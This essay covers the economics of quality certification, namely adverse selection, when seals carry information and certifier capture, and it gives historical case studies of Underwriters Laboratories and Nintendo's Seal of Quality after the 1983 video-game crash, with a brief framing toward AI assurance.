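# Quality certification after technology market collapses, and what it suggests for AI assurance

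## Why buyers need certifiers, and when a seal carries information

Quality certification serves buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. Someone other than the seller examines a product, process or organisation and states whether it meets set criteria. The Chicago Board of Trade graded wheat from 1848, and in 1894 American fire insurers opened a bureau to test electrical fittings, which grew into Underwriters Laboratories. By 2009 it tested almost 90,000 products a year, and manufacturers put its mark on 20 billion items (Barnett 2011, *Intermediaries Revisited*). Similar schemes followed for video games, software, websites and payment systems. In the 2020s companies began offering third-party assurance of AI systems, a broad term for testing, auditing and certification by parties independent of the developer.

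Some of these schemes separated good products from bad, while others sold a badge to almost anyone who paid. Economists have a fairly good explanation of why they differed, which begins with the market for used cars.

### How a market loses its good sellers

Someone who has owned a car for a while knows whether it is good, but a buyer knows only the average quality of such cars. Good and bad cars therefore have to sell at the same price. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) works out the consequences.

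Suppose five used cars are for sale. Their owners value them at $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, and buyers value each car at 25% more than its owner does, so all five should sell. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they will offer at most $3,750, the average value of the five cars to them. The owners of the two best cars keep them. The remaining three are worth $2,000 on average to their owners, so buyers now offer at most $2,500, and the owner of the $3,000 car withdraws. The highest offer then drops to $1,875, because the last two cars are worth $1,500 on average to their owners, and the owner of the $2,000 car withdraws too. Only the worst car sells, which creates $250 of value instead of the $3,750 that selling all five would have created.

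In Akerlof's own example, which is more extreme, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At any price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. Those cars have an average quality of p/2, which buyers value at three quarters of p. Since this is always less than the price, no car sells.

How far the market shrinks depends on how much more buyers value the goods than sellers do. If the buyers of the five cars valued them at 50% more than their owners do, instead of 25% more, three cars would sell instead of one. In Akerlof's example the whole market survives if buyers value cars at twice what owners do. The argument assumes that sellers have no reputation to lose and no way of proving what they know. Where it applies, the damage extends beyond cheated buyers to honest sellers, who lose their trade.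 A seller who improves quality gains little, because the improvement mostly raises average quality and so the price every seller gets.

The term adverse selection comes from insurance, where, as premiums rise, the people who still want cover are increasingly those who expect to claim. Certifiers can face the same problem, because worse sellers tend to seek an easily earned seal more eagerly than better ones.

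### Remedies, and what sets a scheme off

Certification competes with other remedies. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes their weaknesses. Experience with a brand helps little with rare purchases, such as heart surgery, and a driver whose brakes wear out early may not know whether the car was at fault. Warranties tend to cover little besides complete failure. Licensing checks inputs like training rather than what the customer receives. An outside examiner has expertise that buyers lack and can spread the cost of one test over all of them.

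Here, a certification is a statement by someone other than the seller that a product, process or organisation meets stated criteria, and a seal is its visible mark. An audit is an examination of evidence by an outside party, which reports an opinion but need not issue a seal. Accreditation is approval of the certifier or auditor by a higher body. A gatekeeper is a party, such as a retailer or an insurer, that can keep uncertified products from buyers.

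Under the auditee-pays model, the firm being examined chooses and pays its examiner. The problem, as Edelman (2009) states in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, is that the certifier earns a fee only for saying yes. Buyers can pay instead, as the readers of a product-testing magazine do. Stahl and Strausz (2017) note in *Certification and Market Transparency* that both buyers and sellers demand certification, though it plays a different role for each.

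Many certification schemes began for reasons other than a market collapse, meaning a sharp fall in sales or trust across a whole product category. The lemons argument suggests that certifiers should appear after such a collapse, and the video-game crash of 1983 is the usual example. The 1894 electrical bureau began because of insured losses. Fire insurers paid when buildings burned, so they wanted accurate tests whether or not buyers had lost faith in wiring. The website seal TRUSTe began in response to threatened regulation. Edelman writes that its founding companies preferred private certification to privacy rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Firms may also join together to prevent a spiral before it starts.

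What prompts a certification scheme affects whom the certifier has to satisfy. An insurer loses money when its laboratory passes a dangerous product. A scheme built to hold off a regulator has arguably succeeded once the regulator loses interest, even if the seal is of no use to buyers.

A good seller must find the seal worth its price. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) gives a condition for the simplest case, in which bad items never pass. Suppose an item is worth $1,000 if good and nothing if bad, and 70% of items are good. It sells for $700 without a seal and $1,000 with one, so a good seller will pay for a seal only if it costs less than $300. If the item is worth $50 and 70% are still good, the limit is $15, which will not buy much testing. But a seller of cheap goods may lose more from a damaged reputation than it gains by lying about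 quality, and then buyers can believe it without a certifier.

### The test of a seal

In practice bad products do sometimes pass. Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out when a seal should still raise a buyer's confidence:

P(good | seal) = P(seal | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(seal | good) × P(good) + P(seal | bad) × P(bad)]

A seal raises a buyer's confidence that a seller is good only if good sellers are more likely than bad ones to get it, that is, if P(seal | good) > P(seal | bad).

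If 70 of 100 sellers are good, a buyer who picks one at random has a 70% chance of getting a good one. If 90% of the good sellers and 60% of the bad ones have a seal, then 63 good and 18 bad sellers have it, and a seller with the seal has a 78% chance of being good. If the seal is equally common among good and bad sellers, the chance stays at 70%. If 40% of the good sellers and 80% of the bad ones have it, then 28 good and 24 bad sellers have it, and the chance falls to 54%.

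| Good sellers with the seal | Bad sellers with the seal | Share good, among sellers with the seal | Share good, among sellers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 78% | 37% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 80% | 54% | 88% |

In the bottom row, a buyer does better by avoiding the seal. This can happen even when the certifier's test is decent, because the share of sellers with a seal depends on who applies as well as who passes. Suppose the test passes every good applicant and fails a fifth of the bad ones. If all the bad sellers apply but only 40% of the good ones do, the result is the bottom row. This assumption is plausible, because a good seller with an established name has the least to gain from a seal.

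Edelman's test also sets a low standard. When 90% of good sellers have the seal, it can raise a buyer's confidence that a seller is good from 70% to 95% only if no more than about 11% of bad sellers have it.

Edelman proves an equivalent condition: a seal is informative if and only if sellers with it are more often good than sellers without it. This version is easier to check because it requires only an independent measure of quality for both groups. Edelman applied it to website seals and found that TRUSTe's did not meet the condition.

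### Why a certifier may reveal very little

A certifier could fail that test through laziness or corruption. But *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that even a competent, honest monopoly certifier could find that the most profitable seal conveys almost no information.

In a simplified version, five sellers hold products worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 to buyers and nothing to the sellers. Each seller knows the value of its own product. A single certifier can measure value perfectly and charges everyone the same fee. If it publishes exact results, it cannot charge much, because the owner of the $2,000 product will not pay a large sum for a certificate showing that value. Its most profitable fee is $1,500. The sellers of the three most valuable products pay it, and the certifier earns $4,500.

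Now suppose the certifier publishes only which sellers came to it. If all five come, buyers pay the average, $3,000, for a certified product. Buyers assume that a seller who stays away is hiding the lowest quality, so they offer $1,000. Each seller will therefore pay up to $2,000 to be certified, and the certifier collects $10,000. Because all five sellers are certified, buyers learn nothing about the quality of any one product.

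Lizzeri's certifier does a little more than this by revealing whether quality meets a minimum standard. Its only reason to reveal anything about quality is to screen out products that are not worth trading.

*How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) sets out several conditions this result needs. Sellers must know their own quality perfectly, buyers must be able to see who took the test, and sellers must be unable to hide their results. If sellers know no more than buyers do, refusing a test is not suspicious and Lizzeri's certifier earns nothing. If buyers cannot see who took the test and sellers can hide bad results, the certifier can still make money, and a noisy test guarantees it the most. The information has no social value in that model, so a large and profitable certification industry does not prove that certification helps anybody.

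Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel (2026) found in *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* that selling the information differently can reverse this. In their example, an engineer sells reports on a plot of land that has a three-in-four chance of being fit for building. To be sure of selling one complete report, the engineer must charge less than 3/16 of the land's value. Two reports, one on sinkholes and one on soil compaction, can each cost almost 1/8, for a total of almost 1/4. The owner buys both because one more report is always worth having, given what buyers expect. As the engineer splits the evidence more finely, the best design ends up revealing the land's value completely.

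Competition between certifiers can also lead to full disclosure, according to Lizzeri, and so can a change in fees. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators wanted credit-rating agencies to charge flat fees up front, so that a better rating would not earn the agency more. Pollrich and Strausz (2023) show in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* that a certifier whose fee varies by certificate can publish everything and still earn the maximum profit, but one that charges a flat fee has to make its grades less precise to earn the same. Their model leaves out corrupt grading, which was the regulators' worry, so it shows a drawback of the reform but not that the reform was a mistake.

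Lizzeri also takes quality as given. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) instead lets sellers choose their quality, and finds that a certifier raises it, though not to the level that fully informed buyers would get.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue in *Coarse Grades* that pass/fail marks and other coarse grades can leave the public better informed than exact scores, because middling sellers who would never pay to publish a mediocre score will pay for a pass. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, issues pass/fail marks and typically keeps the exact test results confidential. To judge whether a mark is there to inform buyers or to collect fees from sellers, one needs to know how many bad products pass, because the format alone cannot settle it.

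### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

A certifier is captured when it loses its independence to the firms it certifies. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models capture as a bribe for a false certificate. Only the prospect of losing business deters the certifier from accepting.

In each period a new producer arrives with one item, worth anything between 0 and 1 to buyers. Only the producer knows its value. The certifier can learn the value at a cost c and charges a price p. Buyers learn the value after using the item, and if a certificate ever proves false, they never trust the certifier again.

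With honest certification, producers whose items are worth less than 2p do not bother, and their items sell for the average of that group, which is p. The remaining producers, a share of 1 − 2p, buy certificates, so the certifier expects to earn (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period. A producer with a worthless item would get p without a certificate and 1 with a false top grade, and so will bribe up to 1 − p. Bribes can be clumsy (a consulting contract, say, instead of cash), so each unit is worth only λ to the certifier, where λ is at most 1. Honesty pays when

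λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

where δ is what a unit of income next period is worth today. The left side is the bribe, and the right side is all the future profit that the bribe puts at risk.

Suppose testing is free and bribes are paid in cash. The most profitable honest price is 0.25. The largest bribe is then 0.75 and the honest profit is 0.125 per period, so the certifier stays honest only if it values its future profits at six periods' worth or more. At a price of 0.10, the threshold rises to more than eleven periods, so a lower price makes the certifier easier to corrupt. Strausz finds that the price may have to go above the monopoly level to keep the certifier honest, though in this example doing so helps very little.

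Competition makes honesty harder to sustain in this model. Two certifiers who split the customers at a price of 0.25 would each need twelve periods instead of six to outweigh a bribe, because the bribe stays the same size while each earns half as much from future business. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. Lizzeri, by contrast, finds that competition makes certifiers reveal more. A monopolist has more to lose by lying, but it can also more easily offer a seal that reveals little. *Opacity and honest certification*, by Pollrich and Wagner (2013), connects the two results by pointing out that nobody bribes a certifier whose seal reveals nothing.

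Strausz's model also explains why producers hire an outside certifier instead of building their own reputations. A certifier that takes a bribe from one producer risks losing the future business of many. If testing is free and bribes are paid in cash, a certifier is easier to keep honest than a producer once the market has three or more producers.

Strausz's argument is weakest on detection, because it assumes that buyers always learn the true quality at once and all walk away after one false certificate. Someone who buys a badly insulated lamp may notice nothing for years. Real schemes therefore need surveillance (repeat checks such as factory visits or retesting) and the power to revoke a certification. Strausz thinks capture is relatively rare and points to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after falsely certifying the accounts of the energy company Enron. Barnett disagrees and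 lists a long run of failures by auditors, rating agencies and law firms, many of which stayed in business. Barnett's list is the better guide, since counts of known cases leave out every certifier that nobody caught.

### How an empty seal survives

If buyers were fully informed, they would ignore a worthless seal, sellers would stop paying for it, and the scheme would fold. Edelman gives two reasons why this may not happen.

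Some naive buyers trust a seal whatever its record, and even a small share of them can make it profitable for a seller to buy one. Suppose a shop has 50,000 visitors a year and 5% of them believe in the seal. If one in ten of those believers makes a purchase because of it, and each purchase earns the shop $30, the seal brings in $7,500 a year. The shop gains from any annual fee below that, even if the other 95% of visitors distrust the seal. Online sellers can measure the effect by showing the seal to a random half of their visitors and comparing sales.

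Other buyers learn, but slowly, and judge a seal by the firms that held it in earlier years. A certifier that starts with respectable members builds trust that worse applicants can later benefit from. If buyers learn slowly, the average quality of certified sellers should fall over time, as Edelman later found at TRUSTe, whereas naive buyers could support a seal that carried no information from the start.

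Barnett adds that even sophisticated buyers may have no other certifier to turn to. A rival needs years to build a name, and switching to it costs money, so an established certifier can let its standards slip up to the point where switching becomes worthwhile. Barnett does not think heavier liability or easier entry for rivals would reliably help, since either can reduce the profits a certifier would risk by lowering its standards. Barnett is more hopeful about nonprofit and mutual certifiers, whose managers have less to gain from lax standards, and observes that nearly all the leading certifiers in finance had given up such forms in the years before the 2008 crisis.

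## Electrical fires, insurers and the Underwriters Laboratories mark, 1893–1940

The first American electrical safety mark was a response to fire losses, not a market collapse. Sales of electric lights and motors were growing in the 1890s, but faulty wires and switches were starting fires.

In 1892 insurers considered refusing to cover the World's Columbian Exposition, due to open in Chicago the next year. Its halls were built of plaster and jute and contained miles of wiring, and the Palace of Electricity worried the insurers most. They brought in William Merrill, a young engineering graduate who inspected electrical work for Boston's fire insurers. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history, Merrill had already asked the Boston insurers to back a system for testing equipment before it went on sale, but they had refused. His inspections in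 Chicago helped persuade the insurers to cover the fair. Some electrical fires broke out, though UL's *Our History* says none was major.

In 1894 two insurers' associations paid for Merrill to open a laboratory in Chicago, in a room above a fire-salvage crew's horses. Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923) puts the value of the equipment at about $350. The laboratory held the copyright to the book, so its anecdotes deserve some suspicion. The first report found that an asbestos paper was fireproof but useless as an insulator. In 1895 the staff carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The insurers' national association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, then took over as sponsor. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901, and two years later the board paid for a much larger building.

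### From written standard to label

UL's process began with a written standard that set minimum requirements. The standard for a common two-wire cable, for example, required its metal armour to withstand a pull of 150 pounds for one minute without opening. The standard for fire sprinklers ran to about 30,000 words. Makers had a say in the standards through industry conferences with UL's engineers.

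A maker who wanted approval sent in samples. The engineers tried to reproduce careless use as well as normal use. They operated one batch of switches 6,000 times, and tied down the foot switch of a hot-air hand dryer to see whether the dryer would set fire to anything nearby. In 1916 a test took a month on average, though some took ten days and others six months. About half of the products passed. Makers could often correct a failed product with minor changes and pay for another test.

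The engineers could only recommend approval. A council of insurance and government officials made the decision by postal vote, and UL's rules barred anyone with a personal interest in the outcome. If the council agreed, UL put the product on a list that it sent to insurers, inspection bureaus and city officials. If a product failed, UL sent the maker a detailed report and told nobody else. Buyers could see which products had passed, but they could not tell a rejected product from one that had never been submitted.

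A listing showed that some samples had been good, which is weak evidence about units made later. UL re-examined some listed products at least once a year, and in 1906 it added a label for individual goods. UL's *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* connects the label to the 1903 fire, which killed 602 people. The theatre's extinguishers were tubes of baking soda, and Merrill apparently saw how easily anyone could sell bogus safety equipment. Brearley instead says that UL added the label because makers needed help keeping their approved status.

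Before releasing any labels, UL sent an engineer to the factory, wrote a handbook of checks for that product and gave the maker a copy. An inspector checked the first batch against the handbook and then came back regularly, preferably when goods were ready to ship and, as Brearley puts it, "sometimes by surprise". In one year of the Depression, UL made more than 63,000 inspections at 2,150 factories, or about 29 per factory. For fire hose, an inspector watched a pressure test of every 50-foot length.

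UL also checked goods after they had left the factory. Each year it removed and tested between four and five thousand sprinklers that had hung in buildings for months or years. In 1935 it sent out two mobile laboratories to test products at dealers. These checks could catch problems that a factory visit would miss, such as corrosion.

Factory visits sometimes surprised manufacturers. One owner of twelve plants thought UL's inspections were unnecessary because the company's own rules were stricter. UL's inspectors found that some of the plants ignored those rules and that none of the company's own inspectors were rejecting defective goods. Fixing all the problems took three years.

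In industries with many makers, UL scored failures with demerits. In one test of roofing material, a maker with a 5% failure rate received 30 demerits, and one with 7% received 48, because any rate above 6% drew an extra penalty. Each maker could compare its score with those of its rivals, whose names UL replaced with code letters. A maker that collected too many demerits got a telegram ordering it to stop using the label. UL then investigated the factory and usually restored the label once the maker had fixed the fault.

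### Insurance terms and city codes

The people who checked for the label were mostly professionals. City electrical inspectors could see whether a contractor had installed a wire properly but could not judge the rubber around it, so they relied on the label, as did insurance inspectors. Owners wanted insurance at the best rate, so contractors bought labelled goods, wholesalers stocked what contractors would buy, and makers applied to UL. Homeowners benefited without having to know what the label meant, which is a big advantage over a seal that works only if ordinary shoppers notice and understand it.

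A 1922 auction in Brooklyn gives some idea of what approval was worth. The auctioneer told electrical dealers that a case of receptacles had approval, and it sold for $10 per hundred. When the buyer found that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer had to resell the case, and the best offer was $4. This is one anecdote from a promotional book, but it fits Brearley's report that wholesalers found labelled goods easier to sell.

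Insurers gave large discounts to buildings with automatic sprinklers, but only if the sprinklers were of an approved type. UL influenced the rules that cities adopted. Dana Pierce and Alvah Small, who ran the company after Merrill's death in 1923, each chaired the committee that wrote the National Electrical Code, the model for wiring rules across the country. Portland and Los Angeles went further in the 1920s and required a UL listing for every electrical product sold there.

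Each of these gatekeepers would have been easier to evade alone. An uninsured owner could ignore the insurers, and a shop outside Portland could ignore the city's ordinance. But a manufacturer that wanted to sell nationally had to satisfy all of them, and it could do so with the UL label.

### Who paid, and who bore the losses

Insurers paid to set up the laboratory, and by about 1917 Merrill put their total contribution at $250,000. Manufacturers paid for tests whether or not their products passed, and the fee covered the cost of the test plus a share of overheads. They then bought labels, which in 1923 ranged in price from half a cent for a hundred feet of flexible cord to $7.50 for a stationary fire extinguisher. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the National Board and came to depend on manufacturers' fees.

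UL used an auditee-pays model, in which manufacturers paid it to test their products. Charging them even when a product failed removed only part of the conflict of interest, because UL could sell labels only for products it had approved. Label income fell by 45% between 1929 and 1932 because factories were making less, so UL stood to lose income if it turned large customers away.

The main safeguard was that insurers, who bore the losses, still controlled UL's board. In the 1930s, 13 of its 15 trustees were officers of insurance companies. Insurers also needed accurate information to set premiums. An insurer can accept even a high risk if it has priced it correctly, but it loses money when it mistakes a hazardous product for a safe one.

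Insurers lost money when UL approved a bad switch but almost nothing when it rejected a good one, because that loss fell on the manufacturer. The insurers who sponsored UL therefore had a strong reason to prevent lax testing and much less reason to prevent tests that were too strict or too slow.

Brearley writes that a manufacturer whose device had finally passed gave each of four engineers a $1,000 watch. They handed the watches to Merrill, who made the manufacturer take them back. The story is better evidence of the image UL wanted than of how often people offered bribes, but it fits Strausz's argument that a certifier stays honest when it has enough future business to lose. By then UL was issuing more than 500 million labels a year.

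### Complaints about the system

According to Brearley, a label usually cost less than 1% of a product's price, except for goods made in small numbers, so the cost fell hardest on small makers and new products. Testing could also delay a launch for months. Once a product had its label, the maker had to consult UL before changing anything, even to improve it. The rule made sense because products on sale could otherwise come to differ from the tested sample, but it also slowed improvement.

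UL became dominant partly because insurers wanted one set of test results. In the 1890s, laboratories in Boston, Atlanta and Chicago tested generators for acetylene, a gas used for lighting, and published conflicting reports. The insurers resolved the conflict by concentrating the work in Chicago. This spared makers from repeating tests in every city, but left those who disagreed with a result fewer laboratories to turn to.

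Merrill knew the arrangement looked bad. In 1917 he asked the National Board to stop describing the laboratory as "under the direction of" the insurers and to say instead that they had "established" it. He feared an antitrust case, and thought the mere filing of one could cost UL millions of dollars in goodwill.

Some makers resented having to follow an outside body's standards, and the trade press argued about it. Brearley says these disputes eventually persuaded the makers. But he notes that a maker that opposed the tests risked looking as if it had something to hide, so the decline in complaints is poor evidence that makers were content.

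In 1928 a UL official told an audience of political scientists that no legal authority stood behind the laboratory's findings. UL itself had none, but cities such as Portland and Los Angeles had written its listing into law, so a maker it rejected could not legally sell the product there, even if another laboratory thought it was good. Makers could take part in UL's conferences, and public officials sat on its councils, but voters could not remove its trustees. This unelected power over trade seems the most serious of the objections, because it would remain even if the insurers' interest in accuracy kept UL's standards technically sound.

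In 1943 a federal appeals court refused UL a tax exemption on its 1937 profit of $183,000. UL had claimed the exemption as a charitable, educational or scientific body, but the court described its work as "science for the sake of business" and considered any benefit to the public incidental to the interests of insurers and manufacturers. Congress gave UL an exemption in 1954. The ruling does not show that UL's tests were bad, and insurers' self-interest may well have been a better guarantee of careful testing than charity.

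The mark also covered only the hazards that Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tested for. UL acknowledges that its work helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos resisted fire, but inhaling it proved deadly.

### Adoption and fire losses

UL issued 50 million labels in 1915 and more than 500 million in 1922. Its label appeared on more than 700 million items in 1924, and UL still issued over 400 million labels a year in the worst part of the Depression. These figures show that makers wanted the mark, but not that it prevented fires.

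National fire losses rose over much of the same period. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley, 1916) put them at $600,000 a day, or about $220 million a year. By 1922 they had reached $521 million, a record at the time, according to UL (2019). The same page gives $350 million for 1906, but that year is a poor baseline because it included the San Francisco earthquake and fire. Inflation explains part of the later increase, and there were also more buildings, cars and electrical appliances to burn. The totals also include fires from matches, chimneys and lightning, so they cannot show whether the label worked.

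A comparison of fires caused by labelled and unlabelled products of the same type would be better evidence, but no such study appears to exist for these years. Brearley says that UL's work saved thousands of lives a year, but gives no calculation. Brearley also reports that people had largely stopped blaming unexplained fires on "defective insulation", which could be due to better wire or just better investigation.

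The UL mark very probably sorted good products from bad, at least for sprinklers and hose, though its effect on total fire losses is unknown. Makers submitted hundreds of types of sprinkler, and UL had approved only about fifteen by 1923. Fire hose had been notorious for corrupt purchasing and poor quality. At a New York fire in 1908, 42 lengths burst, which contributed to the deaths of three firemen. An inspector who tested every length would have rejected hose that could not hold pressure.

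### Rival laboratories and a for-profit UL

UL's privileged position lasted for decades. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator set up in the early 1970s, at first relied on approvals by UL and Factory Mutual, another laboratory with insurance backing. MET Laboratories, a smaller testing firm, sued for the right to compete. In 1988 the regulator began recognizing any laboratory that met its criteria, which include independence from manufacturers, factory inspections and control over the use of the mark. Under this form of accreditation, a laboratory that stops meeting the criteria can lose its recognition.

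Rival laboratories often test to standards that UL wrote, so they cannot win customers by writing easier rules. They can still compete on speed and price, and a laboratory might be tempted to compete by testing leniently. In Strausz's model, this danger arises when several certifiers share a market. Accreditation helps only if the regulator notices the lenient testing.

In 2012, UL moved its testing business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions. One non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, writes the standards, and another, UL Research Institutes, is the parent of both. UL Solutions had revenue of $2.68 billion in 2023 and listed on the New York Stock Exchange the following year. The split partly separates writing standards from charging companies for testing, although the non-profit parent still controls the testing company and benefits from its profits. Outside shareholders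 now own part of UL Solutions, and unlike the insurers who once ran UL, they do not pay for the fire when a bad product passes. They lose money only if the failure leads to lawsuits or drives customers away.

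## Video games after the 1983 crash: Nintendo's licensing system and the ESRB

Unlike the electrical safety mark, Nintendo's Seal of Quality followed a market collapse. American revenue from home video games fell almost 97%, from about $3.2 billion in 1983 to about $100 million in 1985. Atari, which made the leading console, had lost more than $536 million by the end of 1983, and its owner sold the console business the next year. Many shops stopped selling consoles or cut their stock sharply.

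Nintendo, a Japanese company known in America mostly for the arcade game *Donkey Kong*, entered this market in 1985 with the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES). Its games had a seal on the box and a chip in the cartridge, and the console would not run a cartridge without the chip. By 1988 American home game sales were back up to about $2.3 billion, and Nintendo had 74% of them. The chip and the contract terms behind it probably mattered much more than the seal, which often gets the credit.

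### Why sales collapsed

Until 1979 Atari made every game for its own console, later called the Atari 2600. Then four of its programmers left to found Activision and publish their own games. Atari sued but could not stop them, and the companies settled in 1982. The console had no way of checking who had made a cartridge, so other companies followed. About 100 games were on sale for the console in June 1982 and more than 400 by December. David Crane, one of Activision's founders, said that the newcomers, many of whom had investors' money but little experience, made "the worst games you can imagine".

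The best-known explanation for the crash is that many games were poor, and it fits Akerlof's account of the used-car market fairly well. Shoppers could learn little about a game from its box, and when shops began to sell bad games for $5, many people bought those instead of good games at $35. By the middle of 1983 the market for full-price games had shrunk badly. Activision, whose *Pitfall!* had sold more than four million copies, made deep cuts and turned to computer games.

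The $5 price, though, was largely a result of overproduction. Activision's Jim Levy had estimated that the whole market would buy about 60 million cartridges in 1982. Atari alone made about that many, and at least 50 other companies made one or two million each, so the industry produced around two cartridges for every one it could sell. Shops tried to return the surplus, but many of the new publishers had no cash for refunds and soon went out of business, so the shops sold the stock for whatever they could get. Much of this would have happened even if every game had been good.

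Home computers also took customers from consoles. In June 1983 Commodore cut the price of the Commodore 64 to $300, and some shops sold it for $199. It played better-looking games than a console and could also handle word processing and household accounts. Sales of computer games grew between 1983 and 1984 and overtook those of console games. But the home computer business also slumped from the middle of 1984, and computer games did not come close to replacing the lost console revenue.

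Lunney (1989), in the law journal article *Atari Games v. Nintendo*, blames the crash on the consoles. They were much worse than the machines in arcades, so even a good game that made full use of the hardware soon became boring. If that is right, keeping out bad cartridges would not have saved the market, and a better console might have revived it without a quality seal.

Overproduction seems to best explain why sales fell so fast, and bad games and cheap computers probably deepened the fall. Sales stayed strong in Japan and Europe, so people had not lost interest in video games in general. Nintendo blamed the crash on a flood of bad cartridges and repeated this in its legal filings. It may have believed this, but the explanation was also convenient because it justified giving Nintendo control over who could publish.

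### How a game got its licence

Nintendo first had to persuade shops to stock a console at all. It designed the NES to look like a video recorder, sold it with a toy robot and promised New York shops that it would pay them back for unsold stock. The promise dealt with the shops' main grievance from the crash before Nintendo's seal had any reputation. In the 1985 test, Nintendo sold about 50,000 consoles, half of what it had shipped.

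Publishers needed a licence from Nintendo to sell NES games, and had to submit each game for review. According to a 2019 article on the games website Nintendo Life, which drew on David Sheff's book *Game Over*, Nintendo's staff scored games on a 40-point scale and suggested improvements. When Electronic Arts submitted *The Immortal*, the staff asked for fuller music, more than one life for the player's wizard, changes to the combat and a scoring system. Electronic Arts made all the changes except adding the scoring system. Nintendo also made publishers remove offensive images.

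The publisher then gave its finished program to Nintendo. According to Mailland's *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death*, Nintendo added the secret code that unlocked the console, put the program and code on cartridges, and sold them to the publisher, which distributed them to shops. The publisher paid in full before production began and could not return unsold copies, so it took the loss if it misjudged demand. Nintendo also decided how many copies of each game a publisher could have, which let it prevent excessive orders. These rules addressed the overproduction of 1982.

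The lock was a pair of chips running a program called 10NES, one in the console and the other in the cartridge. When a player inserted a cartridge, the chips exchanged a timed sequence of signals. If the signals stopped or did not match, the console reset itself about once a second, which made the screen blink and the game unplayable.

This gave Nintendo much tighter control than UL had over electrical goods, because Nintendo made every copy itself and did not need factory inspectors. A lamp with a fake UL label would still light up, but a cartridge with a fake seal would not run, so shoppers and shopkeepers did not have to check anything.

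The lock could check only where a cartridge came from, not whether the game was any good, and it sometimes rejected genuine cartridges. A few small companies got round it, some by sending a voltage spike to disable the console's chip and others by plugging their game into a licensed cartridge and using that cartridge's chip. They still had trouble getting their games into shops.

The licence also limited each publisher to five new NES games a year. A publisher could not sell a version of an NES game for a rival console for two years, and it could not sell its cartridges outside the United States. It had to sell every game under Nintendo's trademark, so players might remember Nintendo's name rather than that of the company that wrote the game.

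Howard Lincoln, who later became chairman of Nintendo of America, argued that the limit of five games made publishers careful because it left them little room for mistakes. The argument has some force, but the limit applied to good and bad publishers alike, so a company could release five bad games if they passed review but not ten good ones. Konami, which made *Contra* and *Castlevania* and was one of the best publishers on the system, set up a second label called Ultra to get round the limit.

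### What the seal promised

The first seal, from 1985, read "This seal is your assurance that NINTENDO has approved and guaranteed the quality of ...", according to Super Mario Wiki's *Official Nintendo Seal*. Another fan encyclopedia, Gamicus' *Nintendo Seal of Quality*, records a second version for games by outside publishers, with "evaluated and approved" in place of "approved and guaranteed". If so, Nintendo guaranteed the quality only of its own games and made a weaker promise about the games it judged as an outsider, which shoppers had most reason to worry about.

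In 1989 Nintendo shortened the text to "Official Nintendo Seal of Quality", which was vaguer than the original sentence because it did not indicate what Nintendo had checked. In 2003 the company dropped the last two words, leaving "Official Nintendo Seal". Nintendo later told American customers that the seal is "your assurance that this product is licensed by Nintendo". Since 2012, licensed accessories have carried the "Official Nintendo Licensed Product" seal. According to Nintendo's *Licensed Products and Merchandise*, this seal means that the company has evaluated and licensed the product for use with its systems.

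Nintendo kept the broader promise longer in Europe, where the seal was called the "Original Nintendo Seal of Quality". In the manual for a handheld console, Nintendo (2013) still told buyers that the product met its standards for "excellence in workmanship, reliability and entertainment value". On Nintendo's European site, *How do I identify original or licensed accessories?* gives the same seal a much narrower meaning, that a product "works correctly". Nintendo's explanations of the similar gold seals in America and Europe ranged from a contract with the company to a promise of entertainment.

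### Did the seal restore quality?

Many bad games had the seal. Nintendo Life accepts that the NES had its share of them, but thinks there would have been more without Nintendo's review. Giant Bomb's *Nintendo Seal of Quality* says the seal never meant that a game was good, only that it had met the conditions for a licence. Both are the views of enthusiasts, and neither gives a count of bad games.

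Edelman's test is hard to apply here because nearly every NES game in the shops had the seal. The seal could help a shopper avoid the few unlicensed games, but not choose among the licensed ones. Giant Bomb says that people generally consider the unlicensed games poor, which counts in the seal's favour, though good developers may have had little reason to go without a licence.

A missing seal could also mislead shoppers. Tengen released *Pac-Man*, *R.B.I. Baseball* and *Gauntlet* under licence before it broke with Nintendo, according to NES World's *Atari Games Corp. vs. Nintendo of America* (1997). It then sold *Tetris* and *Ms. Pac-Man* without a licence. These two games had no seal because of a dispute over contract terms, and Tengen's version of *Tetris* was very good.

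Nintendo sorted games earlier, during review, when it rejected them or sent them back for changes. Judging that review would require knowing how many games Nintendo rejected and how bad they were. A rejection rate is available for UL, but there doesn't seem to be one for Nintendo.

Markets without such a lock give some idea of what would have happened had Nintendo not used one. The Famicom, the Japanese version of the NES, had no lock chip, yet about 6.5 million Japanese homes had a Famicom by 1986. Sheff writes that a glut of inferior games hurt Nintendo's business there, which is why the head of its American branch wanted stricter contracts. Computer games had no gatekeeper at all, and in Britain they outsold console games until 1991. In the United States the locked console did better, and by the end of the 1980s Nintendo's yearly sales were larger than the market for all home computer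 software. So a games market could do well without a certifier, though Nintendo's controls may still have helped after the American crash.

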